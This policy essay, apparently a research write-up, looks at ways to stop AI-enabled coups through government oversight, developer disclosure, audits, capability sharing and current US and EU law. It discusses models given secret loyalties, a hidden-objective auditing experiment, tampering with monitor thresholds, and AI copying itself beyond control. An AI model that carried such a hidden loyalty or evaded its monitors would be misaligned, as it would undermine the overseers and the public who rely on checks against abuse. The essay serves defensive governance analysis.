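Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael raised a specific fear of this kind, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No military could accept that in the middle of an operation. The potential plotters in the coup argument also include the leaders of frontier developers, so a company that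 could switch off an army's AI at will would be dangerous too.

Anthropic had no such switch. A fixed limit that both sides agree to in advance is also very different from a veto that a company exercises case by case. Fixed limits are useful because the executive usually decides first what "lawful" means, and courts may review that decision much later or, if the work is secret, never. They also cover uses that legislators have not yet considered, a point Anthropic made about surveillance.

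The democratic objection is still a good one, but it supports letting Congress decide at least as much as letting the secretary decide, since voters elect legislators as well as presidents. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every agency without giving a company any say. Contracts are a poor substitute because one company's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract, as long as other vendors are willing. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Contractual limits can still gain time and make the argument public, as Anthropic's did.

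### Watching how the state uses AI

A rule gives little protection if nobody can check whether it is followed, and outsiders can see very little of how governments use AI. Much of the riskiest work is classified, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to examine it. Government contracts also often require zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps no record of what users ask or what the AI answers, so it cannot check either. The version of Claude built for national security did record risk scores for prompts, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see them.

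Forethought wants the government to keep comprehensive logs of its own AI use and to designate them as federal records. The government could keep these logs even under zero data retention, which restricts only the supplier. The proposal would also make it harder for an agency to quietly delete evidence. But the agency that misused the AI would still hold the logs, so an outside body would need its own copy or a reliable way to detect gaps.

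Automatic flags would deal with part of the secrecy problem. Software would report suspicious AI behaviour directly to a congressional committee or to a body like the FISA court, which rules in secret on surveillance requests in intelligence cases. Cleared overseers could then learn of a problem without waiting for an agency to disclose it. But if an agency's AI handles a million tasks a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the committee would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold for flagging would cut that number, but whoever sets the threshold can also use it to hide suspicious behaviour, so the executive should not control it alone.

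This is one reason Forethought wants legislatures and courts to have strong AI tools of their own, along with training, technical fellows and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. AI could sort the flags and search the logs far faster than committee staff. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than officials, because it reasons in writing and leaves records automatically. That advantage holds only if the written reasoning reflects what the system is really doing.

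Two further proposals rely on people. One would give the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, more capacity to examine AI in national security. The other would give staff in that field better legal protection when they take concerns to Congress. As automation advances, fewer people are left to witness an abuse. Their disclosures become more valuable but also rarer, so they cannot replace the logs.

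Forethought concedes that some rules will slow the adoption of AI and prefers those that sacrifice little capability. It also expected oversight to become more attractive if the president's opponents controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and take control in January. The new majority will have a motive to investigate, though the president can still veto new requirements.

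### What US rules already require

An executive order already requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but a president can revoke it. Forethought would like Congress to refine those requirements and put them into statute. The requirements are more about what AI tells people than about whom it serves. A system could be accurate and even-handed in every answer and still compile a list of opposition donors for the finance minister.

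Congress went somewhat further for the military in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Congress set no minimum standard for the models to meet, leaving that choice to Pentagon officials. They work for a secretary who said in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

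The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The cut-off is therefore poorly suited to preventing coups. A strategy model that only ten senior officials can use is a much greater concern than an office assistant with 50,000 users, but the law would guarantee an assessment only for the assistant.

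Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must send Congress a strategy by 31 January 2027 that includes guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse. That wording is broad enough to cover a coup, but the committee consists mainly of senior Pentagon officials, who would be writing rules against misuse by their own superiors. It has no budget or staff of its own and has to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Both sections apply only to the Defense Department, so neither would affect an order to the tax agency.

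## Oversight of AI developers and shared access to powerful AI

Laws on how government agencies use AI don't cover a model that is used only inside the company that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think some may never be released. A company can pull further ahead of competitors by using its best model to speed up its own research, which gives it a reason not to sell that model. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing. While the model is used only internally, a chief executive could also have a secret loyalty built into the next one.

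### What developers would have to disclose

Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to know what a developer's models can do, including models that only its own staff use. They care most about the models' skill at AI research, weapons research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Outside evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally.

Developers would also report who uses their systems, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. These reports would reveal, for example, if a chief executive's office began using a tenth of the company's computing power on an unnamed project, which a list of capabilities would not show.

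For systems that do military work or AI research, several trusted bodies would get the full model spec, and the public would get a redacted version. Developers would also publish how well their models follow the spec, what safeguards they have against coups, and their own estimate of the risk.

Davidson and colleagues would ideally make all of this public, but they accept that some of it would help foreign rivals or criminals, or give away trade secrets. They still want that part shared with many of the developer's employees, officials in the executive, expert bodies such as AI safety institutes, and legislators. The legislators should include several from every major party, because members of the president's party would have a motive to keep quiet if only they knew of a problem. Davidson and colleagues also want legislators to demand the information instead of waiting for it, especially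 when the developer is part of the government.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and technical safeguards

A developer planning to misuse its AI would not say so, so independent auditors must check that its disclosures are accurate and its redactions justified. What they can detect depends heavily on their access. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and others, who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors should therefore see the training data and, ideally, the code that produced it and that code's change history.

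Companies will resist opening their most valuable secrets to outsiders. One compromise would let auditors question an AI system that can read the confidential material but cannot disclose it. Another would give an internal team full access and outside auditors less, but this is a poor substitute for full outside access when the internal team reports to the person under suspicion.

Whistleblowers are the fallback if disclosure fails, and they need a secure way to report and protection from retaliation. Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers configure AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could replace some of the human witnesses lost to automation, but an executive who controls training could remove the behaviour, so auditors would have to test for it.

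Governments should also require developers to adopt technical safeguards that hold even against their most senior executives. A company could give separate teams different stages of development and have several people review all the code. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Any later change to the model would alter its fingerprint, so this would expose tampering after training, but not a secret loyalty inserted during training. Finally, a designated team would try to steal an unguarded model or plant a loyalty under realistic conditions. A regulator could ask for the results without having to specify each safeguard in law.

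### Supervising weapons research

A company with very capable research AI might design new weapons without hiring anyone who could object. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the government to supervise any private weapons research that could enable a coup. The government's own research would need supervision by both the executive and the legislature, and ideally enough staff that somebody would raise the alarm.

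Supervision has to begin before AI capabilities become dangerous, so developers and auditors would test for them regularly. For now, proponents suggest tracking how good AI is at AI research. They expect that skill to come first because the work is purely digital, and it could then improve weapons research very quickly.

Factories would need even closer supervision, based on what they could make rather than their intended product. A plant that builds delivery drones would be covered if its owner could quickly and quietly switch it to making armed ones. In the United States, the executive could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, and Congress could use subpoenas, regulation and conditions on funding. A president who wanted the weapons for a coup would not demand those reports, so Congress's powers matter more in that case.

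### Who should get which capabilities

Outsiders can object if they have information about what AI developers are doing, but they may also need AI as powerful as the coup plotter's. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing different kinds of AI capability in different ways.

Military capabilities would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee them. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the armed forces. Access would widen once the most serious vulnerabilities were fixed. A defender who finds a vulnerability could exploit it instead of fixing it, so several people would monitor the work. Executives and the staff who do a model's final training should not do this work, because they are best placed to give the model a secret loyalty.

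Auditors and employees on many teams would have access to AI research capabilities. No small group should have much better models than everyone else, or much more computing power to run them. The public would have access to strategy capabilities, such as political planning and forecasting, where possible. The main exception would be persuasion capabilities so powerful that universal access would be destabilising. For these, trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, would get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives.

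Sharing a powerful AI capability reduces the risk of a coup but increases the risk that a terrorist or a foreign government obtains it. In a simple hypothetical model, each additional holder independently has a 50% chance of stopping a plotter who has the same capability, and each holder has a 1% chance of leaking it.

| Independent holders | Chance that nobody stops a given plotter | Chance of at least one leak |
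|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 63% |

Even counting each added holder as another potential plotter, the risk of a successful coup with five holders is only about a third of the risk with one, and with ten it is about 2%. Most of the protection comes from the first few holders, while the danger of a leak keeps growing with each one added. For dangerous capabilities, this favours a small group of holders, provided they are independent.

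Davidson and colleagues warn that giving nobody access would avoid both risks only if the safeguards were impossible to get around, because the first person to defeat them would be the only one with access.

### The early-access order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary US scheme for sharing frontier models before release through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement.

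The order fits the proposals well in one respect, because it comes close to giving hacking capabilities to defenders first. It directs officials to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it mentions rural hospitals and local utilities. But the test covers only hacking, so a model that was brilliant at political strategy but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

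The order refers to access for "the Federal Government", but every federal body it names is in the executive branch. It gives Congress and the courts no role, and its confidentiality terms could make it harder for agencies to share what they learn. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, when an official would not describe its contents. Tucker's (2026) *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* reports that many details were still confidential a few days later. The framework could contain a provision for Congress, but no public information shows this.

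Congress is also behind in its everyday AI tools. The Senate has approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for staff, according to FedScoop. But *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that in September Senate offices still could not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. The Senate imposed that restriction itself, so it could lift it without the president's consent.

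A 30-day lead is short, and today's models are far from the ones in the coup argument. If AI capability doubled every four months, a month's lead would mean about 19% more capability. But if four developers each released a covered model every four months, with the releases a month apart, the executive would almost always have at least one model that nobody else outside its developer could use. Forethought cites such privileged access as one reason to worry about how governments use AI. The order allows for limits on how agencies may use the models, and those limits matter more than the number of days, because an agency that may only test a model for security holes gains much less than one that may ask it for political advice.

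The government's influence over who gets access next is a further concern. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers that saw this happen may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary scheme.

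### One national project

A government could merge its country's frontier developers into a centralised project. Davidson and colleagues argue that this would raise the risk of a coup in several ways. The project would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting secret loyalties, so no outsider could reliably audit it. Its own audits would be unreliable too, because the AI systems doing them might have the same secret loyalty. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models. Every agency and military unit would depend on the same systems, with the same flaws.

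Centralising AI development in one project would end the race between domestic companies, which could leave more time and money for safety work. The project could also protect its models better against foreign spies and make it harder for AI systems to copy themselves to outside computers. But merging American companies would not end a race with China, and security against foreign spies would not prevent misuse by the project's own director. Davidson and colleagues are unsure how these considerations balance out, but they would avoid centralising unless other risks make it necessary.

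If a government goes ahead with a centralised project anyway, they want it to centralise as little as possible. A partnership with private companies would be better than nationalisation, and several companies could hold licences to adapt and sell the project's models. Licensing would spread access but would not reduce the danger that the shared model has a secret loyalty.

Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project. The Quebec Agreement set a precedent during the Manhattan Project by giving the United States, Britain and Canada a joint committee on nuclear weapons. Formal rules would apply the limits proposed for other government AI to the project and guarantee that several bodies share its best capabilities.

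Authority inside the project would also be divided. The legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders, and the most consequential decisions would require agreement from several leaders, or even a legislative vote. The approval requirement would stop a president from quickly installing a loyalist, but it would also make it harder to dismiss a director who was plotting a coup. Allowing a court to temporarily suspend a director would reduce that problem.

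Forethought expects a crisis to prompt such a project, and officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. It therefore wants someone to draft a template now, with mandatory outside audits, oversight that works for classified material, and an expiry date. The expiry date may be the most valuable part, because a leader who wanted to keep the project would have to win a vote to renew it, whereas without an expiry date they would only have to block a vote to end it.

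For now, the Pentagon is not relying on a single AI supplier. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### What current law requires

No US federal law requires the disclosures that Davidson and colleagues want. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, so more than one branch of government can learn of an incident.

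The law was not written with coups in mind. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, certain grave crimes that AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive is still under the developer's control, and it may fit none of these categories. The law's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees who work on catastrophic risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who found a hidden loyalty in a model might have to rely on more general laws.

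The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission is a useful outside check on American developers because no American president can dismiss it, but it cannot stop a developer from supplying the US Army.

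It is less certain whether these powers cover models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers developers' own testing.

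Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three federal bills that would fill part of the gap. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, but it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend parts of SB 53. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. The third, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

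A fourth bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the defense secretary who has access to their models' weights and training, and report past evasions of safeguards. They would have to recertify this information every 90 days and, within 72 hours, report incidents such as the theft of a model. The disclosure list in Vincent's account of the bill is the most detailed of the four, and much of it would help an investigator looking for a secret loyalty.

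| Rule | Status | Who would learn more or gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In operation, voluntary | Executive agencies |
| SB 53 | In force | The public and a California agency, which may inform legislators |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission |
| Obernolte–Trahan | Bill | The public and the Commerce Department |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Bill | Energy Department |
| Lieu–Moran | Bill | Department of Homeland Security |
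| Banks–Gillibrand | Bill | Defense secretary |

Most of the federal measures would send information or power to a department whose head the president appoints, so they would do little against a plotter who runs the government, though they would help against one who runs a company. The simplest remedy is to publish the information, which would then reach Congress, the courts and the opposition without anyone having to choose the recipients. Trahan makes a similar case for her bill, which would place AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open" rather than inside the national security apparatus. For secret material, Congress could require developers to send the same report to the department and to committee members from both parties.

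President Trump has resisted all such rules. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which is nearly the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues recommend. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must act itself and not leave the matter to the states, because AI is central to national security. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

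### When the overseers are the danger

A leader could use oversight as a pretext for putting allies in charge of an AI company. The leader might even sincerely fear a coup by the company, and reason that if someone is going to control the strongest AI, it should be an ally. Those allies would then have the exclusive access to powerful AI that oversight was supposed to prevent.

The risk depends largely on what the overseers can do. An auditor who can read a developer's records but cannot alter its models would be of limited use to a plotter. An official who can order shutdowns is much more dangerous, because a president could switch off the models that opponents rely on and leave the government's running. If Congress passes the Lieu–Moran bill, the law should require a judge's approval for any shutdown lasting more than a few days. Giving overseers information also carries some risk. The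 Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers. A list of everyone with access to a model's weights would also show a plotter whom to recruit.

Who appoints the overseers matters as much as who appoints the officers who approve drone orders. A takeover would be harder if each major party in the legislature named some of the overseers, and fixed terms would stop a president from replacing the rest at once.

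The objection about regulatory capture is that companies will shape the rules for their own benefit. They could weaken the rules or make compliance so expensive that only the largest firms can manage it. That would leave fewer developers, which would increase the risk of exclusive access. Thresholds such as the $100 million one in the Banks–Gillibrand bill protect small firms from the cost, but do less to prevent large firms from writing the rules.

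The June order shows that the industry has influence. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final version cut the draft's maximum government review period from 90 days to 30 after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

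The change gave testers two fewer months to find dangerous flaws, but it also shortened the executive's privileged access. For preventing coups, it would have been better to keep the 90 days and also let auditors and congressional staff from both parties use the models.
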